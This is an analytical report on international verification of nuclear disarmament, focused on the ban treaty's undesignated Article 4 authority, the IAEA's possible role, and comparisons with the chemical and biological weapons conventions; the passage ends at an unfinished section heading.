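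The resolution directs the group to examine technical problems and possible solutions, assess the lessons of earlier projects, let interested states join the discussions, and preserve knowledge about verification within the UN. The last objective includes assuring the world "that States are focused on this matter". Preserving knowledge is important because the IAEA lost or shredded some of its own files on South Africa. But the experts will have no right to visit a weapons site, and if a government announced that it had dismantled a hundred warheads, they would have no authority to ask for evidence.

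The experts should try to reach consensus, but if they fail, each may put a separate view in the report. A single country's expert therefore cannot block the report, as could have happened in the earlier groups or under China's proposal. This may reduce cooperation from the countries that matter most. Russia and the United States, which objected most strongly to the group, own about 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. They may still nominate experts, if only to monitor the discussion. If they don't, the group will lack almost everyone who has helped to dismantle a large arsenal or inspected one under New START.

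Support for the UN's work has also weakened in the NPT. Earlier drafts for the 2026 review conference welcomed an expert group, but later drafts only noted it. As of early December 2026, the new group has not met. It is due to report to the General Assembly session that opens in September 2029, when member states may decide whether to extend its work.

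## The ban treaty's undesignated authority

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is the only global treaty that requires its members to appoint an authority to verify nuclear disarmament. It bans them from developing, possessing, testing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, and it took effect in January 2021. Under Article 4, the parties "shall designate a competent international authority or authorities" to negotiate and verify the end of any nuclear weapons programme that a member has or recently had.

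None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes, so the authority would have had no arsenals to inspect so far. But a nuclear-armed state that joined would face deadlines from its first day, and it could not meet all of them unless the authority existed.

### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways in. It can disarm and then join, or join and then disarm.

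Paragraph 1 covers a state that disarms before joining. If it had nuclear weapons at any time after 7 July 2017, it must cooperate with the authority, which verifies that its weapons programme is irreversibly gone and reports to the other parties. The state must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers its declared civilian material and gives credible assurance that it has no undeclared material or activities. Talks must begin within 180 days of joining, and the agreement must be in force within 18 months. The cut-off date exempts South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs a quarter of a century earlier and joined as an ordinary party.

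Paragraph 2 covers a state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons. The state must take them off operational status immediately and destroy them by a deadline that the treaty left the parties to set at their first meeting. Within 60 days it must submit a legally binding plan, with dates, to eliminate its weapons programme and eliminate or irreversibly convert the plants that support it. In the treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the plan "shall then be negotiated with the competent international authority". The authority then submits the negotiated plan for approval to the next meeting of the parties or review conference, whichever comes first.

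Under paragraph 3, such a state must begin safeguards talks with the IAEA by the day it completes the plan, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. The state then sends the UN secretary-general a final declaration that it has met its obligations.

Paragraph 4 applies to countries that host another country's nuclear weapons, as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American bombs. A host that joins must have the weapons removed by another deadline and then send the secretary-general a declaration. Paragraph 6 lists the authority's duties under paragraphs 1, 2 and 3 but omits paragraph 4, so nobody is assigned to check the host's declaration. The omission is strange because an empty bomb vault would be one of the easier things to inspect, with no warhead design to protect.

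Paragraph 5 requires every state with duties under the article to report on its progress at each meeting until it has finished.

Paragraph 6 requires the parties to designate the authority and provides a fallback. If a state that has nuclear weapons, or had them after the cut-off date, becomes a party before the others have designated an authority, the UN secretary-general must convene an extraordinary meeting "to take any decisions that may be required". The treaty sets no deadline for the meeting and doesn't specify what happens if the parties fail to agree.

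### Why the negotiators left the body unnamed

The first draft of the treaty, from May 2017, dealt in detail only with states that had already disarmed. It gave the IAEA the job of checking that their declarations of nuclear material were correct and complete. In the second round of talks, the negotiators added the option of joining before disarming. This meant someone would have to agree a disarmament schedule with a government that still had nuclear weapons, and then verify their destruction. The final text leaves this work to an unnamed competent authority and keeps the IAEA for safeguards.

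The conditions of the negotiations probably explain much of this. The delegates had about four weeks, and none of the nuclear-armed states took part. Among the participants, only South Africa had dismantled its own bombs, and nobody knew what access a present-day nuclear power might accept.

Brazil and Mexico, which led the parties' early discussions of the authority, later defended the vagueness. Their paper *Designation of a Competent International Authority/Authorities* (2022) calls the lack of detail "a virtue" because it leaves the parties free to choose one body or several and to adapt the arrangements later. They point out that the treaty says "designate" and not "establish", so the parties can create a new agency, use an existing one, or combine the two. In their view, the provision for an extraordinary meeting shows that the negotiators expected the choice to take time.

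These are good reasons for leaving the inspection methods open in 2017, but weaker reasons for not naming an inspector. The NPT named the IAEA as its inspector in 1968, three years before the agency's members agreed on what the inspections would involve. However, the IAEA had already inspected civilian reactors by 1968, whereas no organisation had verified the dismantlement of a warhead by 2017.

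### If a state with 100 warheads joined

Suppose a state with 100 warheads deposits its ratification with the United Nations on 1 January 2028. The treaty takes effect for it 90 days later. The parties' first meeting, in 2022, set a ten-year deadline for destroying warheads, which can be extended by up to five years. The table assumes that the ten years start on the day the treaty takes effect for the state, and that the parties hold their next regular meeting from 27 November to 1 December 2028. Those dates come from *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, a blog analysis by Perera (2026).

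| Step | Time allowed | Date in the example | What happens if there is no authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect for the state | 90 days after ratification | 31 March 2028 | The UN secretary-general must call an extraordinary meeting |
| State takes its warheads off operational status | None | 31 March 2028 | The state can do this, but nobody verifies it |
| State submits its elimination plan | 60 days | 30 May 2028 | The plan goes to the other parties instead |
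| State and authority negotiate the plan | Until the next meeting | 27 November 2028 | **The process stops** |
| Parties approve the plan | At that meeting | 1 December 2028 | They have no negotiated plan to approve |
| State destroys its warheads | 10 years | 31 March 2038 | It can go ahead, but without an approved plan or inspectors |
| State begins safeguards talks with the IAEA | By the day it completes the plan | 31 March 2038 | The talks can begin, but nobody can confirm that the plan is complete |
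| Safeguards agreement takes effect | 18 months | 30 September 2039 | The IAEA can still apply safeguards to the material it knows about |
| State makes its final declaration | None specified | After September 2039 | The state can send it, with no independent finding to support it |

So the process would stop about two months after the state joined. The extraordinary meeting is supposed to prevent this, but it would leave little time to negotiate the plan. An authority that already existed would have 181 days, from 30 May to 27 November. If the extraordinary meeting took place at the end of June and designated a new body that day, the body would have 150 days to hire negotiators, study the state's weapons complex and reach agreement. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, after fifteen years of inspections under START I.

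The parties could miss the November meeting and call another extraordinary meeting, which requires a request from one party and support from a third of the others. The state could probably still meet the ten-year limit despite the delay. Dismantling all 100 warheads would take only four years at 25 a year, a slow pace compared with the United States, which dismantled more than a thousand a year in the early 1990s.

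A delay could do more harm to the evidence. A government that had just renounced nuclear weapons might not want to store 100 of them while other countries argued about who should inspect them. The more eager it was to disarm, the more likely it would be to dismantle the weapons without waiting for inspectors, who would then find containers of metal and a set of records, as they did in South Africa.

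The joining state would also be a full party by the time of the extraordinary meeting, so it would have a say in choosing the authority that inspects it. That isn't necessarily improper, since the state must be willing to let the authority in. But states outside the treaty might wonder how the choice was made.

A well-prepared government could avoid most of these problems. It chooses when to deposit its ratification, so it could open talks a year or two beforehand, giving the parties time to designate an authority before it joins. A government that disarmed during a political upheaval might not have that time. South Africa joined the NPT only 17 months after its president ordered the destruction of its bombs.

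### The work since 2022

When the parties first met, in Vienna in June 2022, Brazil and Mexico advised them not to choose an authority yet. They recommended that each party name a contact person within 60 days and that an informal working group study the question between meetings. The group would first consider what kind of verification the treaty needed, then define the authority's mandate, and then decide on its structure. Brazil and Mexico took this step-by-step approach from *Fit for Purpose*, a 2019 article by Tamara Patton, Sébastien Philippe and Zia Mian, who proposed an "evolutionary strategy" for carrying out and verifying the treaty.

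The paper leaves many questions for the working group, including who on the authority's staff would negotiate, how they would keep the other parties informed, how inspectors would handle classified information, and whether the treaty needs definitions of its terms. It notes that the NPT has managed without a definition of a nuclear weapon. It also says the authority must be able to complete its tasks within the deadline for destruction.

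The meeting nevertheless set the ten-year deadline for destroying warheads before anyone had worked out the tasks. It also gave host countries 90 days to have foreign weapons removed. It created the working group and a Scientific Advisory Group, whose 15 members advise the parties on nuclear weapons and disarmament. Mian became one of the advisory group's two chairs. The group can recommend ways to verify disarmament but has no power to inspect.

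New Zealand has chaired the working group since 2022, first with Mexico and then with Malaysia. By 2023 the group had drawn up a list of questions to study. The chairs presented its next report at the parties' third meeting, in New York in March 2025. According to an unofficial automatic transcript (United Nations, 2025), they expected the work to take many years and proposed six further lines of inquiry.

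The chairs reported that every expert they had consulted thought disarmament could be verified without spreading weapons secrets. Most of these experts had worked on verification. The chairs also cited the International Partnership, which had reached a similar conclusion from its own exercises. The experts increasingly favoured a system that was as simple and flexible as possible, but New Zealand's delegate warned that it would probably still be "highly intrusive".

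New Zealand also paid for research on two basic questions that the treaty leaves open. Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg, a member of the Scientific Advisory Group, studied what counts as part of a nuclear weapons programme. Article 4 requires a state to eliminate its programme as well as its bombs, but it is unclear whether that includes a uranium mine or a physics institute. Nick Ritchie's project at the University of York examined what a state's duty to "cooperate" means in international law, and the options for an authority. It also looked at how irreversible earlier cases of disarmament had been, including France's closed production plants and the Royal Air Force's loss of its nuclear role. Like the inspectors in South Africa, the researchers treated irreversibility as a practical question of how hard it would be to rearm.

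Austria's delegate suggested that the parties start by appointing the test-ban organisation to verify the TPNW's ban on nuclear testing, and called this a possible "key deliverable" for the 2026 review conference. The step would have taken little money or effort, but it would not have provided the authority that Article 4 calls for, because a seismic station that can detect an underground test can't show whether a state has dismantled a warhead.

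### The review conference of 2026

The treaty's first review conference ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. *TPNW First Review Conference*, a guide by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), says the conference was to examine progress on the action plan the parties had agreed in Vienna. By then the treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to Perera.

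Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urges every state outside the treaty to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties also set up a voluntary system of international help for victims of nuclear weapons and agreed to continue their work between meetings, according to ICAN's summary, reposted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). Perera adds that they made the Scientific Advisory Group permanent.

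The conference most likely did not designate an authority, though only the text of its decision on Article 4 could confirm this. Neither ICAN's summary nor Perera's list of the main results mentions a designation. A newsletter of 6 December by Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese disarmament campaigner, includes verification among the areas where the conference made progress, but that may refer only to a new programme of study. A designation would have been the biggest step under Article 4 since 2022, so campaigners are unlikely to have overlooked it. It is also unclear whether the parties accepted Austria's proposal on nuclear tests.

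### The objection that the treaty has no verification

The United States, Britain and France oppose the treaty mainly because they think nuclear deterrence keeps them safe, but they also criticise its verification provisions. In December 2020 NATO, to which all three belong, said the treaty "lacks any rigorous or clear mechanisms for verification". It added that no state with nuclear weapons had signed, so the treaty would not eliminate a single nuclear weapon.

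NATO was right about the text, which contains no inspection procedures for warheads. But the treaty has eliminated no weapons because no nuclear-armed state has joined, and more detailed procedures would probably not have changed that. The NPT, which NATO presents as the proper route to disarmament, doesn't even require its parties to designate a verifier.

Russia and China, which also reject the ban treaty, have less reason to complain about the missing procedures. They hold that verification should fit the particular case, and under Article 4 the authority negotiates a separate plan with each state that disarms.

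Western critics object more specifically to the treaty's rules on civilian inspections. Article 3 lets ordinary parties keep the IAEA safeguards they had when the treaty took effect, without accepting the Additional Protocol, a newer agreement that gives inspectors wider access and helps them look for undeclared material. Yet Article 4 requires assurance about undeclared material from states that have just disarmed. The critics are right that a treaty written in 2017 could have required more of everyone. But the NPT does not require the Additional Protocol either, and some of the ban treaty's supporters, including Brazil, have long refused to make it compulsory.

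The hardest objection is that the authority could not lawfully learn how a warhead works if it drew its inspectors only from the treaty's present members, all of which are non-nuclear-weapon states. Shea's work on information barriers and the zero-knowledge comparisons of Glaser, Philippe and their colleagues partly solve this secrecy problem, but neither method can establish that the first object inspectors see is a real warhead. The ban treaty's supporters would instead avoid measuring individual warheads.

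### Counting the material instead of the warheads

New Zealand's delegate described this approach to the March 2025 meeting. Experts at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and Princeton University developed it for states that give up all their nuclear weapons. Glaser, Mian, Patton and Philippe have all worked at Princeton. The approach would work roughly as follows.

1. The state declares how much fissile material it has in total, without saying how much is in each warhead.
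2. It moves all of this material, including the warheads, into a secure area. The IAEA monitors the area from outside.
3. The state opens the rest of its weapons complex. Inspectors go through it to verify that no warheads or fissile material remain there.
4. Inside the closed area, the state dismantles the warheads on the agreed schedule. It mixes the material down until its form reveals nothing about the weapons.
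5. Inspectors measure the material as the state disposes of it, and keep a running total.
6. When the closed area is empty, they compare the total with the original declaration.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state has 100 warheads containing 4 kilograms of plutonium each and another 100 kilograms in storage, and so declares 500 kilograms. If inspectors find 494 kilograms, the 6-kilogram gap is below the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. If ten of the warheads were dummies without plutonium, inspectors would find only about 454 kilograms and know that more than five bombs' worth was missing.

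The inspectors therefore never have to decide whether a particular object is a real warhead, a problem that the British-Norwegian exercises could not solve. The state gains nothing by using a dummy, because the plutonium it should have contained is still missing at the end. This works only under a treaty that requires the state to give up all its warheads, because a state that kept some would never empty the closed area.

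The approach has two weaknesses. Other countries might wait up to ten years to learn whether the material in the closed area matched the declaration, while the state still had intact warheads there. The approach also relies on the declaration being complete. If the state had 520 kilograms and hid 20, it could declare 500 and deliver 500, and its accounts would balance. Inspectors would then have to find the hidden material in the rest of the country or notice the discrepancy in old production records.

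For a small arsenal, the records might be good enough. An error of 2.5 per cent, as in the American plutonium accounts, would be 12.5 kilograms in a 500-kilogram stock, so inspectors would have some chance of noticing that 20 kilograms were missing. In an arsenal the size of Russia's or America's, the same percentage error could conceal hundreds of bombs.

The ban treaty's supporters also argue that inspections under it would be cooperative. Brazil and Mexico contrast "cooperative transparency" with the methods of US-Russian arms control, in which each side kept its weapons and suspected the other. New Zealand's delegate argued that a state that joins will have decided that nuclear weapons have no value or even "negative value", and will look for ways to prove that it has given them up.

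South Africa behaved this way, and its openness made up for large gaps in the evidence. But the argument assumes that the whole government has changed its mind and will not change it back over the next ten years. It also does little to address rival states, which most need convincing. If Pakistan joined the treaty, India would want to know whether every warhead was gone. India is outside the treaty, and verification designed by friendly states for a friendly state might not reassure it.

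### Who could do the job

Brazil and Mexico list several existing organisations with relevant experience, but none of them covers all the work of verifying disarmament. The list includes the IAEA, the test-ban organisation and two Latin American bodies. OPANAL oversees the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone, and ABACC inspects civilian nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina.

| Task | Existing body with the closest experience | What is missing |
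|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a plan with the disarming state | IAEA, which negotiates safeguards agreements | A mandate to bargain over a disarmament schedule |
| Accounting for fissile material | IAEA | Working equipment for material in secret forms |
| Monitoring the dismantlement of warheads | None | A trained staff and a tested procedure |
| Verifying that former weapons sites are empty | IAEA, from its work in South Africa | Experience with a large weapons complex |
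| Detecting nuclear tests | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | The right to inspect sites, until its own treaty is in force |
| Approving the plan | The TPNW's parties | An authority to negotiate the plan and submit it |

The IAEA is the obvious choice for the authority. It already has inspectors and laboratories, a disarming state has to sign a safeguards agreement with it anyway, and Austria has urged the parties to involve it more closely. But the parties could not assign it the work unless its Board of Governors agreed. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India all have seats on the board in practice, and all reject the ban treaty. Brazil and Mexico also warn against carrying the unequal relations between nuclear-weapon states and other states into the new arrangements.

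That danger is real but may be smaller than it looks. If Pakistan or North Korea asked the IAEA to verify that it was disarming, the other nuclear powers would have little reason to block the request, whatever they thought of the treaty behind it. The board might prefer a direct agreement between the agency and the disarming state, which the IAEA's Statute allows. The ban treaty's parties could then designate the IAEA for work it was already doing. Rivals outside the treaty would also be more likely to believe an agency if they sat on its board.

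A new body would answer only to the ban treaty's parties, and they could design it to negotiate as well as inspect. Its main disadvantage is that it might have no work for decades. Under the treaty, a disarming state should bear the cost of verifying its own disarmament, but until one joins, the other parties would have to pay the staff. They already struggle to finance more immediate needs. Arete News reports that the 2026 conference put off creating a trust fund for victims of nuclear weapons and tests, although some victims are now old and ill.

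A new agency would also have to find people who understand warheads, and nearly all of them work for nuclear-armed states. It could hire some individually, as the IAEA hired Kelley, but good weapons engineers are unlikely to wait for a country to disarm.

The treaty allows for "authorities" in the plural, so the parties could divide the work. The fissile material approach already assumes this, with the IAEA monitoring the closed area and a separate inspectorate for the ban treaty measuring the material that comes out. This arrangement uses each body's strengths, but evidence can get lost when one hands over to the other. The IAEA's figures for the closed area might also disagree with the other inspectorate's measurements, so the parties would need to agree before inspections began on who would decide whether the state had cheated or an instrument was wrong.

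So far the parties have waited and studied the question. This costs little, and it avoids building an organisation for a state that may never join, or whose arsenal may need a different kind of inspection. No nuclear-armed state shows any interest in joining. But if the parties were still waiting when the first one joined, it would have to promise to cooperate with an inspector it could not identify.

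The parties could lessen this problem without setting up a full inspectorate. If they designated a small office to negotiate elimination plans and asked the IAEA in advance what it would be willing to verify, the process in the example would no longer stop after two months. The office would need only a few diplomats and technical advisers, some of whom could come from the Scientific Advisory Group. It would not solve the shortage of people who know how to dismantle a warhead, but a government considering disarmament would have someone to contact. The parties' next regular meeting, which Perera says Indonesia will chair, is two years away.

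## Why no body was created: the explanations tested against the cases

Since 1968 governments have approached verifying nuclear disarmament in six ways. Inspectors examined a country's actual weapons or bomb material in only two of them, the US-Russian treaties and the IAEA's work in South Africa.

| Case | Who checked | What they checked | Mandate | Who paid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
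| NPT, Article VI | Nobody | Nothing | A duty to negotiate, with no inspector | The parties, for their conferences | Three review conferences in a row without an agreed outcome |
| US-Russian treaties | American and Russian inspectors | Missiles, bombers and the number of warheads on single missiles | INF, START I and New START | The two governments | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the last treaty expired in 2026 |
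| IAEA | Its inspectors in South Africa; nobody under the Trilateral Initiative | South Africa's uranium and the remains of its bomb programme | A safeguards agreement and an invitation; for the initiative, a model agreement that nobody signed | The IAEA in South Africa; never settled for the initiative | South Africa's account held up; the initiative stopped in 2002 |
| UK-Norway Initiative | British and Norwegian teams | Mock bombs | An arrangement between the two governments | The two governments | The work continued in a group of four countries |
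| Expert partnership and UN groups | Experts, in exercises | Simulated dismantlement | Study and advice only | Member governments and the UN | A new UN group starts in 2027 |
| 2017 ban treaty | Nobody so far | Nothing, since no nuclear-armed state has joined | Article 4, which calls for an authority | The disarming state, if one joins | No reported designation by December 2026 |

Governments and researchers give five explanations for this record. They say that warhead designs are too secret, that the techniques are not ready, that the two states with most of the warheads prefer to inspect each other, that nobody has agreed on a reduction to verify, or that the IAEA lacks the money and its members' support.

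### Secrets

The British-Norwegian exercises are the best evidence for the secrecy explanation, because the inspectors could not confirm that they were following a real bomb. Mayhew and colleagues call the conflict between openness and secrecy "structurally unresolvable", because the facts that would give inspectors the most confidence are the ones states are least willing to share.

But much of the work of verifying disarmament involves no warhead secrets. Inspectors could look at a missile silo, a closed plutonium plant or an empty bomb vault without learning how a warhead works, yet no international body has a standing mandate to check that states have given those up either. The Trilateral Initiative counts against the secrecy explanation even for classified material, because the United States and Russia dropped the initiative without finding a technical obstacle. If they had feared only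 leaks, they could have begun with plutonium in unclassified form.

Secrecy limits what inspectors can see, which explains why American and Russian inspectors counted covered cones on missiles and never watched each other dismantle a warhead. It doesn't explain why there are no international inspectors.

### Unfinished techniques

According to Mayhew and colleagues, researchers have developed "somewhat mature" systems for identifying warheads, but no treaty has used one. The equipment has also been slow to develop. Scientists did not demonstrate a full prototype of the Trilateral Initiative's system until seven years after the project ended.

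South Africa is the counterexample, because the IAEA's inspectors checked its disarmament with methods they already had, mainly weighing, sampling and reading old plant records. The programme was small and the government cooperated, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen with thousands of Russian warheads. But negotiators can choose a task that suits the available tools, as they did for New START.

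One such task would be to track warheads without measuring them. Mayhew and colleagues describe a "Warhead Passport", a design from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. A state would declare where its warheads are and give each an electronic record of its type, location and status. Seals and sensors would show whether a warhead had left a declared site. The state would share the records as hashes, codes that let others check a record later but not read it. None of this would prove that an object was a real warhead. The designers rely on other governments already knowing a good deal about where warheads are, so that a cheater would have to keep up a large-scale deception.

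An earlier tracking scheme, called New Court, dates from 1999. Tracking is weaker than verified dismantlement, and a state could still leave warheads off its first declaration. But if poor equipment had been the main obstacle, governments might at least have tried tracking, which needs the least equipment.

### Two large arsenals

Russia and the United States have about 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, and from 1988 they inspected each other under a series of treaties. Mayhew and colleagues write that this arrangement is easier to manage, gives each side the same access it grants, and involves fewer governments that could complicate it. In 2018 Carlson expected any successor to New START to work the same way.

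The same researchers held a workshop for 25 diplomats, officials and military experts from every UN region. Participants from non-nuclear-weapon states objected that inspections between two nuclear powers leave everyone else to take the results on trust. The complaint is serious because these countries gave up the option of nuclear weapons in return for a promise, but it gives Washington and Moscow little reason to change how they handle inspections.

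Still, the United States and Russia have not always insisted on doing the work alone. They spent six years working with the IAEA on the Trilateral Initiative, and they planned a role for the agency in their plutonium disposition agreement. A preference for inspecting each other also cannot explain the lack of an international verifier since New START expired, because they have not inspected each other in that time.

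### No agreed reduction

Article VI of the NPT fits this explanation very closely, since it sets no number of warheads and no date for eliminating them. New START set limits and a deadline, and its inspectors had a clear job. Carlson noted in 2018 that states had not even agreed on the steps towards disarmament.

The size of the reduction also affects the kind of inspectorate a treaty needs. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10 per cent of 100, and that once every state has disarmed, one or two hidden weapons could be decisive. An organisation built to check a modest cut might therefore be too weak to check the final cut to zero.

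Under the plutonium disposition agreement, the United States and Russia each made a very definite disarmament commitment, to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but the IAEA never verified the disposal. START I and New START also required real cuts, but neither brought in international inspectors. So an agreed reduction seems to be necessary before anyone designs inspections, but it doesn't guarantee that an international body will carry them out.

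### The IAEA's money and members

The IAEA's members allowed its regular budget almost no real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, a period that includes the whole Trilateral Initiative. The initiative's partners never settled who would pay for inspections. Chalmers's organisation later surveyed member states, which backed a disarmament role for the agency but did not agree on how it should prepare.

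Cost matters even to rich governments. Mayhew and colleagues say cost was the main reason the United States and Russia replaced START I with the lighter New START instead of extending it.

But this is the weakest of the five explanations. South Africa's inspection was cheap because it took so few people. Inspecting a large arsenal would cost far more, but a treaty can require the disarming state to pay, as the 2017 ban treaty does. There is also little evidence that the IAEA's members stand in the way. The agency's board never voted on the Trilateral Initiative's inspections or those planned for the plutonium agreement, so the members never had the chance to refuse them.

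### Chemical weapons: a deadline and an inspectorate

In 1993 governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Unlike Article VI of the NPT, Article IV of the convention specifies in detail what owners must do with their weapons.

1. The state declares its chemical weapons and immediately opens them to inspectors, who check the declaration on site.
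2. From then on, it may not move the weapons anywhere except to a destruction plant.
3. It begins destroying them within two years of the treaty taking effect for it, and finishes within ten years of the treaty's own entry into force.
4. It submits a detailed plan at least 60 days before each year's destruction and reports on the results within 60 days of the end of that year.
5. Inspectors and their instruments monitor the storage sites and the destruction plants.
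6. Within 30 days of finishing, the state certifies that it has destroyed everything it declared.

The owner pays for both the destruction and the verification unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise.

On 7 July 2023, workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical munition. OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, 72,304 tonnes in all. This was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction, according to a statement quoted in an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

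Chemical weapons stocks were concentrated in even fewer hands than nuclear warheads are. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts the American declaration at nearly 30,000 tonnes and the Russian one at about 40,000, together well over 90 per cent of the total. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement in 1990 to inspect each other's chemical disarmament, though it never took effect. So an international inspectorate can be created even when two countries own most of the weapons and are used to inspecting each other.

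The convention also allowed for that habit. If two states have a sound verification agreement of their own and keep the OPCW fully informed, it can limit itself to supplementary checks. It may also monitor how they carry out their agreement. New START had no such provision, and its inspection reports went only to Washington and Moscow. A similar clause in a future nuclear treaty would let other countries see some of the evidence without sending their own people to Russian or American missile bases.

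Governments also did not wait until the technology was ready. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons sixteen years after the ten-year deadline passed in 2007, partly because it had trouble finding safe methods that local communities would accept. However, the technology that was not ready was mostly for destroying the weapons. Inspectors could check a nerve agent by sampling it, which they could not do with a nuclear warhead.

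Like other inspectors of declared weapons, the OPCW verified only what its members admitted to having. The Arms Control Association reports that the OPCW and many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping and using secret stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave its parties nine months to destroy any biological weapons they had, but it created no inspectorate. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, explains that the parties were supposed to police each other. A state with suspicions could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

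In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits by international staff. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. On 25 July that year the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said no amendment could make it acceptable.

Mahley's main argument, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the chemical weapons model does not work for biology. Only a limited number of plants make the chemicals needed for nerve agents, and they are recognisable, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered a small and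 fairly arbitrary selection of them, and inspectors would have visited only some of those.

Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and must declare 500 of them, and inspectors visit 50 a year. The chance that they visit any particular one of the 10,000 is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5 per cent a year, and about 5 per cent over ten years. A government with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it out of the 500 it declared. Mahley also argued that visits could expose commercial secrets and American research on defences against biological attack.

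Most other governments disagreed with the decision. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just endorsed Toth's text as the basis for a final decision. The United States also would not endorse further negotiations, according to Whitehair and Brugger, and the talks collapsed.

Ward thinks the talks would have failed in any case. They worked by consensus, so any state could block an agreement. Russia wanted to set quantities of dangerous microbes below which a laboratory would count as innocent, and at first it wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise investigations. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign to let an outside panel overrule governments that refused to export sensitive equipment.

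Ward is deeply suspicious of Russian and Iranian motives, but the consensus rule makes his prediction believable. A government could call the text a good basis for a decision and still hold out for changes. The American refusal meant that no other government had to reveal whether it would accept the text.

Governments did not return to the subject in earnest until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group has discussed verification, but its most advanced proposals are for two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to organise international assistance. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that a plan to approve both at a special conference in 2025 had wide support, but Russia blocked it.

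By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group is further from success than that figure suggests, because states can withdraw their consent to any passage until they have accepted the whole report, and they left several of the hardest questions until last. On verification, the United States objected to wording about "legally-binding" arrangements, while other delegates worked on a list of topics for a further working group to discuss. So even if the group succeeded completely, the result would be more talks about verification, and an inspectorate would still be some way off.

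NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls, which helped divide the protocol talks a quarter of a century ago, among the issues still in dispute. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider its report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

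### The difference that best explains the outcomes

| Treaty | Do the main owners of the weapons belong? | Deadline | Can inspectors recognise the important sites? | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Ten years to destroy all of them | Mostly | OPCW |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Nine months to destroy all of them | Rarely | None |
| New START | Yes, both parties | Seven years to meet limits | Mostly | None; the two parties inspected each other |
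| NPT, Article VI | Five of the nine | None | Mostly | None |
| 2017 ban treaty | No | Ten years to destroy all of them | Mostly | Not yet designated |

The biological convention set the shortest deadline for destruction but created no inspectorate, so a deadline alone is not enough. The ban treaty also has a deadline, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The chemical convention is the only case in which the main owners promised to give up all their weapons by a set date and inspectors could recognise most of the relevant sites.

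Nuclear weapons are closer to chemical weapons than to biological ones in this last respect. A state can't make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and it needs unusual facilities to produce either. An undeclared enrichment plant is as suspicious as an undeclared nerve agent factory. Hidden warheads are much harder to find, but hidden chemical shells are also hard to find, and governments still created the OPCW.

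The lack of an agreed reduction explains the cases best, but what matters is whether the owners have decided to give up the weapons entirely. New START limited the American and Russian arsenals but left thousands of warheads in each. Both sides still had military secrets to protect and worried mainly about each other, so neither gained much by admitting inspectors from Brazil or Norway. A ban on a whole class of weapons gives every party a reason to want proof. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that a ban can also be simpler to verify than a limit, because a state has fewer security reasons to keep inspectors away from weapons it no longer intends to use.

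The owners of chemical weapons had largely decided to give them up before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Congress ordered the Pentagon in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. By the end of the US stockpile's destruction, Voice of America was calling it "obsolete". None of the nine nuclear-armed states considers its nuclear weapons obsolete, and the number of warheads available for use is rising.

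Three kinds of weapon are too few to settle the matter. Chemical and nuclear weapons differ both in how secret their designs are and in whether their owners decided to give them up, so the comparison alone can't separate the two effects. The evidence favors the owners' decision as the explanation, because the nuclear-weapon states have not accepted an international disarmament inspectorate even for the plants and missiles that hold no warhead secrets. Secrecy would matter much more once they had decided to disarm, when it would become one of the main causes of delay.

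### Should a body come before an agreement?

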